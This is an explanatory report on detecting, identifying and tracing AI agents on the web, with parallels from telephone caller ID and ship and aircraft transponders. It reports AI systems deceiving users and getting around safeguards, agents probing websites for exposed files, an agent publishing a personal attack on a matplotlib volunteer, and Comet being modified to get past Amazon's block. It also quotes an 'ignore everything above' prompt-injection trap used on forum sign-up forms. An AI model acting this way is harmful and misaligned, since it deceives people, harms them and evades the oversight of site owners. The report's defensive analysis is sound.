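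The owner of the computer an agent runs on can see much more than a website can. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a free tool that helps organisations find unapproved agents on their own Windows machines. It combines weak clues, such as which programs are running and which remote services they contact, and can detect even a short script that calls a model. This could help a company find an agent that an employee or intruder is running on its equipment, but it doesn't help a website dealing with an agent on a stranger's laptop.

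Most of *Signals in the Noise* is a proposal. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace and rate how easy each is to detect, but they base the ratings on interviews and published research, not trials. Only four interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure, and one suggested clue, misplaced emojis in automated system checks, comes from a single anecdote. The interviewees disagreed about the whole approach, and one thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people. Bollinger and colleagues say they had no confirmed real-world incident to test their ideas against, though the Hugging Face intrusion took place the following month.

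The strongest data in the study come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents in which the systems did things such as deceive users or get around safeguards. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. This is good evidence that public sources can reveal misbehaviour, but users had posted these transcripts themselves, and an investigator would have no such transcript for a stranger's agent running on a private computer.

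Outsiders can reconstruct an agent's actions when it leaves records on public services, as a case from October shows. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They used only web archives and a website-scanning service's public reports to reconstruct how agents apparently researching health statistics had gone on to probe sites for exposed files and reach test versions of several websites. As far as they know, the data the agents retrieved from those test versions was already public.

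Majid and colleagues started with reports that named OpenAI, so their work does not show that someone could have identified the operator from public records alone. Some records of the agents' activity were also erased or inaccessible, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

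## How websites treat agents that declare themselves

Tracing matters less if agents say openly what they are, but many websites turn such agents away. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security writer Schneier published two letters about this from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents. The letters are the senders' own accounts, and Schneier did not report checking their figures. Nothing in the letters proves that software wrote them without help.

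### Two letters from agents

One sender called itself Tenner and said it ran on Anthropic's Claude. It had a rented server, a small budget for model use, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It said it disclosed that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted.

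In 20 hours, Tenner wrote, no identity check stopped it, because it ran into other obstacles first:

| Obstacle | What Tenner reported |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | They blocked it at four servers of the social network Mastodon, most servers of the discussion network Lemmy, the newsletter service Substack and two domain-name services. |
| Address reputation | GitHub and the forum Hacker News refused its data-centre address. |
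| Account age | A Lemmy site deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. |
| Payment delay | Five services for selling work or receiving money would have paid out too late. |
| Computing cost | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which would not fit in the server's memory beside the agent. |

Tenner concluded that sites block bots that identify themselves just as they block those that don't, which gives operators a strong incentive to conceal their bots.

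Parts of this account hold up, such as Tenner's method of receiving email without buying a domain, which follows the internet's mail standard. Its statements about Hacker News are less reliable, because it first wrote that the site refused its address outright, then that the site let it register and hid its posts from other readers. The finding about identity checks also depends heavily on the deadline, since a two-day payout would arrive too late for a 24-hour task whether or not the payment company would later have asked for a passport.

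Bots have some ways to label themselves, contrary to Tenner's claim that they have none. Mastodon and Lemmy both have a setting that marks an account as automated, and Web Bot Auth lets operators sign requests. But an agent can use the setting only after it has managed to register, and a signature helps only at sites that check it.

The other agent, called agentatwork, had studied the sign-up forms of Lemmy sites. It tried 497 sites, got answers from 477 and found 257 that required a written application. Eight of those included an instruction for language models in the form. The largest site's form ends with an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and type the answer to 24+24. A person will probably skip that line, but a language model that follows it answers 48 and reveals that it is a bot. Another site wrote its instruction in invisible characters.

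The percentages in the letter are correct. Eight of 257 is 3.1%, and the eight sites have 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or about 13%. The 13% could mislead, because the largest site alone has 58,455 of those users. The hidden instruction has 56 characters as decoded in the letter, but the agent counted 59. Invisible start and end markers might explain the difference.

These traps are prompt injections used as a defence. They can reveal that a language model filled in the form, but not what the applicant wants to do on the site. A model that recognises the trick will pass, and agentatwork expected the traps to catch only naive models. It said it had not applied to any of the sites, because the question was there to catch agents that answered as though it were meant for them. A less scrupulous agent that spotted the trap could have joined.

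### Defences built for abusive bots

For about 30 years, people online could usually assume they were dealing with other people. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Georgetown University researcher DiResta explains that sites inferred this partly by asking for things that were easy for one person and hard for a machine. Most of Tenner's obstacles work similarly, by making it slow or expensive to do something thousands of times, as spammers and password thieves need to do.

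CAPTCHAs began as distorted words that people could read more easily than software could. Later versions used a checkbox that secretly scored the visitor's mouse movements, and the ones after that graded visitors without showing them a test. Some sites also asked for a phone number because phone numbers were harder to get than email addresses, but virtual phone numbers weakened that check.

Address reputation is based on what earlier visitors did from a network address and what kind of network it belongs to. Data-centre addresses tend to score badly because a criminal can rent many of them quickly and few people browse from one. A new customer can inherit the bad record of whoever rented the address before. In a related check for email, the receiving server looks up the name registered for the sender's network address. Only the owner of the address block can register that name, so Tenner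 could not do it from its rented server, and one of its seven messages bounced.

Account-age rules slow down spammers who open a new account after each ban, because each replacement must wait, for example, seven days. However, a spammer can open a thousand accounts and leave them until they are old enough, while an agent with a one-day errand can't wait. Payment delays give companies time to notice fraud before the money leaves, but they also hinder someone in a hurry more than someone with many accounts.

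When most automation was unwanted, a site lost little by having rules that blocked software. The same rules now block agents running ordinary errands for their users. They are probably hardest on small, honest operators, who have a new server, a new account and no track record.

### CAPTCHAs that machines can solve

For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. People got between 50% and 85% right, depending on the type. In earlier research, programs had scored between 85% and 100% and were usually faster. These results come from different experiments, but they leave little reason to think that a correct answer comes from a person.

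In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) tested Google's picture puzzles with an image-recognition model. Their program solved all of them, without having to complete significantly more puzzles than people did. They also found evidence that reCAPTCHAv2 relied heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history.

This may help explain why a CAPTCHA can still stop an agent like Tenner. A newly rented server has no cookies or browsing history, so it looks suspicious however well the agent solves the puzzle. A criminal can build up a plausible history or take over a real person's browser. The test now partly measures how ordinary a visitor looks, so an honest agent that doesn't try to look ordinary will do badly.

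### The incentive to conceal

Based on Chen and colleagues' test, an operator whose agent uses an honest name such as ChatGPT-User loses access to about a fifth of popular sites. The operator benefits at the other sites only if they treat declared agents better than undeclared ones.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test in which the declared agent ChatGPT-User read a site's robots.txt file, found that it was disallowed, and left. When Cloudflare removed the rule and showed it a block page instead, it left again, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name. In the same investigation, Cloudflare observed undeclared crawling from Perplexity.

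By November 2025, Amazon's robots.txt file disallowed ChatGPT-User (Modern Retail, 2025). Such a rule keeps out only the agents whose operators choose to obey it.

Concealment does not always work. Cloudflare's detection system recognised Perplexity's undeclared traffic as coming from a bot, and the traffic could not pass Cloudflare's challenges. A site that catches a hidden agent may also sue its operator. Operators have the strongest incentive to hide agents that are hard to detect, such as those running in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer.

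Honest operators who don't declare their agents make rogue ones harder to find. Suppose 900 honest agents and 100 rogue ones visit a site, and none of the rogue agents declares itself. If 800 of the honest agents declare themselves, half of the 200 undeclared agents are rogue. If only 100 do, one in nine undeclared agents is rogue, and a site that managed to block every undeclared agent would turn away eight honest agents for every rogue one.

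Rewards for declared agents, such as fewer CAPTCHAs, would change the incentive to hide only if sites also stopped refusing agents simply for being agents, and some companies do not want to do that.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few of its own Amazon accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies had settled terms.

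In August 2025, Amazon noticed that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' accounts while the browser presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and sued Perplexity in November. Its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that within 24 hours of the barrier going up, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get past it.

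#### The two positions

Amazon demands that shopping agents identify themselves, as its Conditions of Use require, and that their operators respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them. In a statement in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Kaba adds that Perplexity's Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that Amazon cannot manage the risk of hijacked agents if it cannot tell which visitors are agents.

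Perplexity argues that the user's permission is enough. In a statement reposted by Sneos (2025), it said that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it uses your credentials and can do only what you can. In Perplexity's view, companies have no right to discriminate against customers because of the AI they use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising. Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome because it has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which it demonstrated in April 2025.

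A law could require agents to identify themselves and also require shops to serve them. Given how Amazon treats ChatGPT-User, Perplexity has some reason to fear that Amazon would block its agent as soon as it identified itself. But Perplexity's comparison between an agent and its user leaves out prompt injection, which can hijack an agent but not a person.

#### The rulings

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the federal law requires a company to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. The company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

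On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the ban eight days later and cancelled it on 4 August.

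The appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, and it did not decide whose permission counts. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, a point the court took from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who enters Amazon's site. The California claim failed for the same reason.

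Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which kept entering Facebook's site after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The judges found that case different because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, were entering Amazon's site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

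The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not setting up a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. A footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that this could expose users to lawsuits if they send an agent to a site without checking its terms. Goldman also sees the case for Amazon, which had made its wishes clear.

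The reasoning may not protect agents that run in the cloud. When Meta's Muse visits a shop, the requests come from a cloud server, not the user's computer, so a court could more easily find that Meta accessed the site. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents broke the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, which should make the agent easier for any site to recognise and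 refuse.

The latest reported step in the case came on 21 September, when Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The courts still have not settled whether a site must consent to a user's agent or whether the agent must identify itself.

### Credentials that name nobody

A site that blocks agents is often trying to stop one person from running thousands of them. It could instead ask each agent to show that a real person is behind it, or that its operator has not exceeded a limit, without asking for a name. In 2024, DiResta and other researchers proposed personhood credentials, which an issuer would give to each person only once.

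One way to build an anonymous credential uses a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards from 2024, includes credentials of this kind. They work roughly like this:

1. A person shows the issuer that they are eligible, for example by proving that they are a real person who has not used up today's allowance.
2. Their software picks a random number, the token, and disguises it.
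3. The issuer signs the disguised token and sends it back.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
5. The agent gives the token and signature to a website. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key and records the token so that nobody can use it again.

An example with small numbers shows how the disguise works. Each result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power.

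| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the token 5, using the secret number 2 | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| The issuer signs 7 | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Remove the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| The website checks 14 | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the website has seen 5 and 14. They could not tell by comparing these numbers that they had dealt with the same person, because a different secret number could have turned another token into 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

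If the issuer had signed only three booking tokens per person per day, the hijacked agent in Porto would have had to stop after three rooms, and the booking site would not have needed to know whose agent it was. A site could also accept a token in place of a CAPTCHA or a seven-day wait, which would give agents like Tenner a reason to declare themselves. Rescorla and Barnes's Anonymous Bot Authentication aims at a similar result for bots.

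Single-use tokens do not let a site recognise someone it has banned. Personhood credentials deal with this by giving each person a different pseudonym at every site. The person's software could calculate the pseudonym from the site's name and a secret in the credential, so it would stay the same on each visit. A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a fact without revealing the information behind it, would show that the pseudonym came from a genuine credential. The site could ban the pseudonym, and two sites could not track the person across the web by comparing pseudonyms.

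### Objections to anonymous credentials

The issuer still has to establish that each applicant is a real person. DiResta describes four ways to do this, and all of them have problems:

| Evidence | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The body | World scans a person's iris | Some people cannot provide the scan, and nobody can replace a stolen one. |
| Government documents | A passport and a video check | A supposedly private system depends on the state. |
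| Other people | BrightID analyses who is connected to whom | Newcomers and isolated people may have nobody to vouch for them. |
| A device | The manufacturer confirms that a phone is genuine | This identifies a device, and one person can own several. |

Being excluded by an identity check can have serious consequences. In India, failed biometric checks in Aadhaar, the national identity system, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. Losing access to a discussion forum matters less, but if many websites demanded the same credential, people without one could lose access to much of the web. The few companies or governments that issued it would then have considerable power over who could take part online.

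People can also sell or lend their credentials. If each credential allowed three bookings a day, a criminal who wanted 300 a day would need credentials from 100 people. That is harder than opening 100 email accounts, but fraudsters already pay people for the use of their bank accounts. The limit would also hinder an honest travel agent who books rooms for dozens of customers.

Anonymity also makes it harder for victims to find out who harmed them. DiResta describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Its operator was hard to find. If the project had required personhood credentials, it could have banned the operator's pseudonym and made it difficult for them to return with another agent, but Shambaugh would still not have known whom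 to hold responsible. An issuer could keep a way to identify people under a court order, but then everyone who used the credential would have to trust the issuer and the courts not to misuse it.

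## Signed caller ID on telephone networks

American telephone companies have had to sign calls since 2021, so their network shows what can happen to a signing scheme after fraudsters have had five years to work around it. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, resembles Web Bot Auth's signatures on web requests, except that the caller's telephone company signs the call.

### Forged numbers

Telephone networks long displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. Someone with internet calling software could enter a bank's number, and the bank's name might then appear on the victim's screen. This practice, called spoofing, also has honest uses, as when a company shows its main number on calls from every desk. US law bans it only when the caller means to defraud or harm someone.

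Spoofing is especially useful for robocalls, which are calls that a machine dials or that play a recorded or artificial voice. If people block one number, the robocaller can display another. The *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, puts wholesale rates at under a cent a minute. Many carriers bill in six-second steps, so a robocaller pays almost nothing when people hang up quickly.

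### An honest call

Suppose a dentist's office in Ohio calls a patient to confirm an appointment:

1. The office's carrier recognises the customer, confirms that it assigned the office this number, and decides how firmly it can vouch for the call.
2. Its software puts the caller's number, the patient's number, the time and the level of assurance into a short record and signs it with the carrier's private key.
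3. The record travels with the message that sets up the call, through any carriers in between.
4. The patient's carrier fetches the signer's certificate, which contains the public key, and confirms that an approved company issued it. It then checks the signature and compares the record with the call.
5. The patient's carrier can use the result in its spam filter or show on the phone that the number is verified.

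The level of assurance is called an attestation. There are three:

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number. |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the right to use the number. |
| C (gateway) | It is passing the call on, for example from abroad, and does not know the caller, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B. |

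The dentist's call gets an A. None of the levels vouches for what the caller intends to say.

An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the rules for certificates. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed in May, lists 11 companies approved to issue the certificates.

### A fraudulent call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, who was behind the calls, had paid $150 for the recording. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls.

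Lingo Telecom, a carrier, signed 3,978 of these calls at level A. It had accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers without checking who held them. The signatures were genuine and the signed number matched the displayed one, so the calls would have passed the receiving carriers' checks. The level A signature made the forged number look more trustworthy than it would have with no signature.

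The signature did at least show which carrier had vouched for the calls. The FCC wrote to Lingo on 6 February, about two weeks after the primary, and the company settled in August. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and referred the case to the Justice Department in December, as it does when someone fails to pay.

### Results since 2021

The largest carriers had to start signing calls in June 2021. Other carriers had later deadlines, and the FCC still exempts a few. TNS, a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that the largest carriers were signing 80% of their calls by mid-2023 (*Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap*, 2023).

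Many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls received by hundreds of carriers using the company's software were signed. That is the highest share TransNexus has recorded, up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

TransNexus also reports how many calls at each level were robocalls. Applied to 100,000 calls, its August figures work out like this:

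| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Share that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 33,800 | 540 | 1.6% |
| Level B | 5,700 | 220 | 3.8% |
| Level C | 8,000 | 620 | 7.8% |
| Unsigned, or level not reported | 52,500 | 1,820 | 3.5% |
| All calls | 100,000 | 3,200 | 3.2% |

The fourth row is calculated by subtraction, on the assumption that TransNexus's overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls. If it does, about 43% of robocalls were signed at one of the three levels, and 17% were signed at level A. An A-level call was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, which is useful to a spam filter but doesn't rule out a robocall. Blocking every call in the fourth row would have stopped about 28 ordinary calls for each robocall.

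Other measurements look worse. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls with caller ID forged to show the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Some of those Bs may have been correct, since a carrier that assigns a B does not vouch for the number.

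Complaints fell sharply at first. The table combines figures from *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, with the FCC's count of complaints about forged numbers. The FTC's figures are for years ending 30 September.

| Year | All unwanted calls (FTC) | Robocalls (FTC) | Forged numbers (FCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
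| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 29,180 |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | Not yet reported |

Signing may have helped reduce number forgery. Complaints to the FCC about forged numbers fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, while complaints about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list fell by only 25%. But regulators introduced other measures in the same years, and people may have stopped bothering to complain. Robocall complaints to the FTC then rose by 46% in 2025.

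The calls have continued. The count in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) includes lawful calls such as reminders. *Robocalls* (2026), an academic study of international spam calls, cites earlier researchers' explanations of why STIR/SHAKEN had failed to reduce the volume of calls.

### Why signed calls still deceive people

Older telephone equipment causes many of the missing signatures. The signed record travels in the set-up message of an internet-based call, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that older links lose it. A later carrier can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller. The dentist's A-level call could therefore reach the patient with a C-level signature or none. One proposed remedy is to send the record separately over the internet.

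Smaller carriers rely more on this equipment. TNS (2025) found that 84% of traffic between seven large companies was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% outside that group. Robocallers seem to have responded to this gap by using the large carriers less. Those carriers' share of unwanted robocalls had already dropped from 8% to 2% in the year to mid-2023, according to TNS.

Carriers also vouch too freely. No customer can have a right to use an invalid number, yet TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of calls displaying one, and other carriers gave an A to 57%. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number, and carriers earn money from the calls they are supposed to vet.

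Some carriers don't have the information they need to confirm that a caller has the right to use a number. A business may get its number from one carrier and make calls through another, or buy its service from a reseller several steps removed from the carrier that signs its calls. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap". It proposes letting the company that assigned a number issue a certificate to the customer, who could show it to any other carrier.

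Even a correct A-level attestation does not show that a caller is honest, since a fraudster can rent a real number. The FCC (2025) reports that robocallers have used internet phone companies with access to real numbers to get around both signing and tracing. This may be why complaints about forged numbers fell again in 2024 while Do Not Call complaints rose by 26%.

### The provider database and traceback

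The FCC has added ways to remove bad carriers. Every carrier must file a plan in the Robocall Mitigation Database describing how it will prevent illegal calls, and other carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed there. Removal therefore cuts a company off from US networks. The database had 10,872 entries in April 2026.

The FCC made little use of this power at first, but it removed more than 1,400 companies between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). The eight providers in the title lost their entries on 13 November, and other carriers had two days to block their traffic.

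Traceback finds the source of a suspicious call. The Industry Traceback Group, which telephone companies run and the FCC oversees, starts with the carrier whose customer received the call and asks which company handed it over. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the carrier where the call began or a company fails to answer. Each carrier has 24 hours to reply. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every step.

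In 2024 the group started 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls and 1,408 of live calls. In 69% of completed cases the originating carrier warned or cut off the caller, down from 84% in 2023. These numbers are small compared with billions of calls, but one traceback can expose the source of a large calling campaign.

But banned companies are easy to replace. Of the 714 carriers that appeared in tracebacks in 2024, 275 had never appeared before. The FCC now proposes that carriers check the owners, addresses and past names of any company whose calls they accept. In November it also voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

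The Governance Authority can withdraw a carrier's right to obtain certificates, but the FCC found that it had done so permanently on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The Authority also acted after FCC enforcement orders, and some carriers it challenged over false attestations corrected their practices.

These measures can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, fears carriers will block its users' calls or label them as spam if the calls get only a C. The FCC has considered making carriers collect a government ID number, a physical address and a second phone number from new and renewing customers. Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reports that 16 groups oppose the plan on privacy grounds. The plan would make anonymous phones much harder to get, including for people with good reasons to want them.

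### What carries over to agents

False attestations are the most worrying precedent for agent schemes in which one company vouches for another's agents. A cloud service that signs requests for thousands of customers is in much the same position as a carrier, because it may know little about them and loses money if it turns them away. A company that signs only its own agents' requests doesn't have this problem.

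Such a service could use its own attestation levels, for example to separate customers whose company records it has checked from those who gave only an email address. An independent body would have to test these attestations and penalise false ones. TNS's count of invalid numbers is a good model for such a test, because an A attestation for an invalid number cannot be correct.

Penalties can be useful even if they don't reach every signer. David Frankel of the conferencing company ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in his data. If a few signing companies similarly account for most bad agents, websites could learn a lot from each company's record, whatever level it claims.

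Traceback may be the part most worth copying. A carrier only has to look up one call and name the company that sent it, which intrudes far less on other customers than a canary search through a model provider's logs. Investigators could similarly trace an agent's web request from the cloud company that owns the network address to its customer, and then to anyone that customer was serving. Cloud companies would have to be required to keep the necessary records and answer quickly. The trail could still end at an innocent person's hacked server, as it might have in the Hugging Face case.

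The failure of older equipment is less relevant. A web request normally travels over an encrypted connection that leaves its headers intact.

Bans are harder to enforce against agent operators than against telephone carriers. Carriers need a licence or registration, and regulators can order every other carrier in the country to refuse their calls. Agent operators need neither, and no authority can make websites around the world block them. Model providers are few enough to regulate like carriers, but operators can avoid them by using an open-weight model. A banned operator can buy a new domain and be back within minutes, whereas a banned carrier has to set up a new company, file a new plan and find another carrier willing to take its calls.

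## Transponders on ships, aircraft and drones

Telephone companies sign calls on their customers' behalf, but ships, aircraft and drones have to identify themselves by radio. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), aircraft use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), and drones use Remote ID. Radar and satellites can often check these signals and find vehicles that don't send them. Nobody has an equally good way to find an AI agent that doesn't declare itself.

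The table compares the three systems. The ship column describes international rules, taken from *AIS transponders* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The aircraft and drone columns describe American rules. Much of the information on drones comes from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by ASSURE, a group of universities.

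| | Ships: AIS | Aircraft: ADS-B | Drones: Remote ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must carry it | Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones, and all passenger ships | Most aircraft in certain airspace, such as around the busiest airports | Drones that their owners have to register |
| What it sends | Identity, type, position, course and speed | Identity, position, altitude and speed | A serial number or session ID, the drone's position and speed, and the position of the pilot or take-off point |
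| Digital signature | None | None | None required |
| Who can receive it | Nearby ships, aircraft and shore stations, and satellites | Air traffic controllers, other aircraft and anyone with a cheap receiver | Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver |
| Main exemptions | Ships that their own government exempts, including many fishing vessels | Some aircraft without electrical systems, and sensitive government flights | Flights at approved sites, and recreational drones under 250 grams |
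| Penalty | Depends on national law | A fine or loss of the pilot's licence | A fine or loss of the pilot's licence |

AIS and ADS-B help ships and aircraft avoid collisions, so most captains and pilots have a good reason to send accurate information. But without a digital signature, a receiver can't confirm who sent a message, and someone with the right equipment can transmit a false name or position.

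Air traffic controllers can compare ADS-B signals with radar, which bounces radio waves off an aircraft and works even if the aircraft transmits nothing. Drones are often too small and fly too low for ordinary air traffic radar to detect. They also need special permission to use ADS-B, so Remote ID is usually the only identifying signal they send.

### False flags and false positions

A ship that trades abroad registers in a country, known as its flag state. The flag state inspects the ship and is responsible for punishing the owner if the ship breaks the rules. AIS messages include a nine-digit number, and the first three digits normally show the flag state.

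A ship sails under a false flag if it claims to belong to a country that has not registered it, so no government takes responsibility for it. A port inspector can uncover the false claim by asking that country, and can look up the ship's history using a permanent number marked on its hull. Tankers carrying oil in breach of sanctions have used false flags, and some also broadcast false positions.

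A register can't expose a false position. Suppose a tanker is loading oil at a sanctioned port while its AIS shows it anchored 500 kilometres away. A satellite image of the anchorage would show no ship there, and an image of the port might show a tanker of the right length. Comparing AIS with satellite images gives four possible results:

| | The satellite image shows a ship | The satellite image shows no ship |
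|---|---|---|
| AIS reports a ship there | The reported position is probably true | The position may be false, or the satellite may have missed a small ship |
| AIS reports no ship there | An unidentified ship is present | There is probably no ship |

A missing AIS signal is informative only when other evidence, such as an image, shows that a ship is there. Without that evidence, a ship that isn't broadcasting looks the same as an empty stretch of sea.

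### Ships that switch off

Sometimes a ship's own earlier signals provide that evidence. If satellites have been receiving a vessel clearly and it suddenly disappears, its crew may have switched AIS off. The disappearance could also have an innocent explanation, such as crowded radio channels or poor equipment, which *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists as the other two basic causes of gaps.

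Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for deliberate gaps in 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They counted a gap only if it met four conditions:

- The vessel was more than 50 nautical miles (93 km) from shore, away from crowded coastal waters.
- Satellites could normally receive more than ten positions a day from a vessel in that area.
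- The gap lasted at least 12 hours.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

They found 55,368 such gaps, involving more than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters. The gaps hid 3.2% to 6.0% of the vessels' activity. The lower figure includes at most two weeks of any gap.

Welch and colleagues tested their rule on gaps that another company had already labelled as deliberate or not, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. If that rate held for the full dataset, nearly 8,000 of the 55,368 gaps had innocent technical causes. The rule's combined score for precision and recall implies that it missed about half of the deliberate gaps in the test.

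#### Lawful reasons for silence

Deliberately switching off a ship's AIS transponder can be legal. IMO guidelines, quoted by the monitoring organisation Global Fishing Watch, let the master do this if leaving AIS on might endanger the ship. The master should normally report it to the authorities if the ship is in a compulsory reporting area. The marine insurers' association IUMI considers the legitimate reasons "highly limited" and gives hiding from pirates as an example.

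Pirates can also receive AIS, and Welch and colleagues found signs that crews switch it off to avoid them. Tuna vessels using purse seines, large nets that encircle a school of fish, often switched off AIS near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, where pirates were active. These vessels had the highest share of hidden activity of any major vessel type, between 10.7% and 20.6%.

American trawlers off Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The US government could still follow them through a separate vessel monitoring system, which sends positions privately to the authorities and which crews could not legally switch off.

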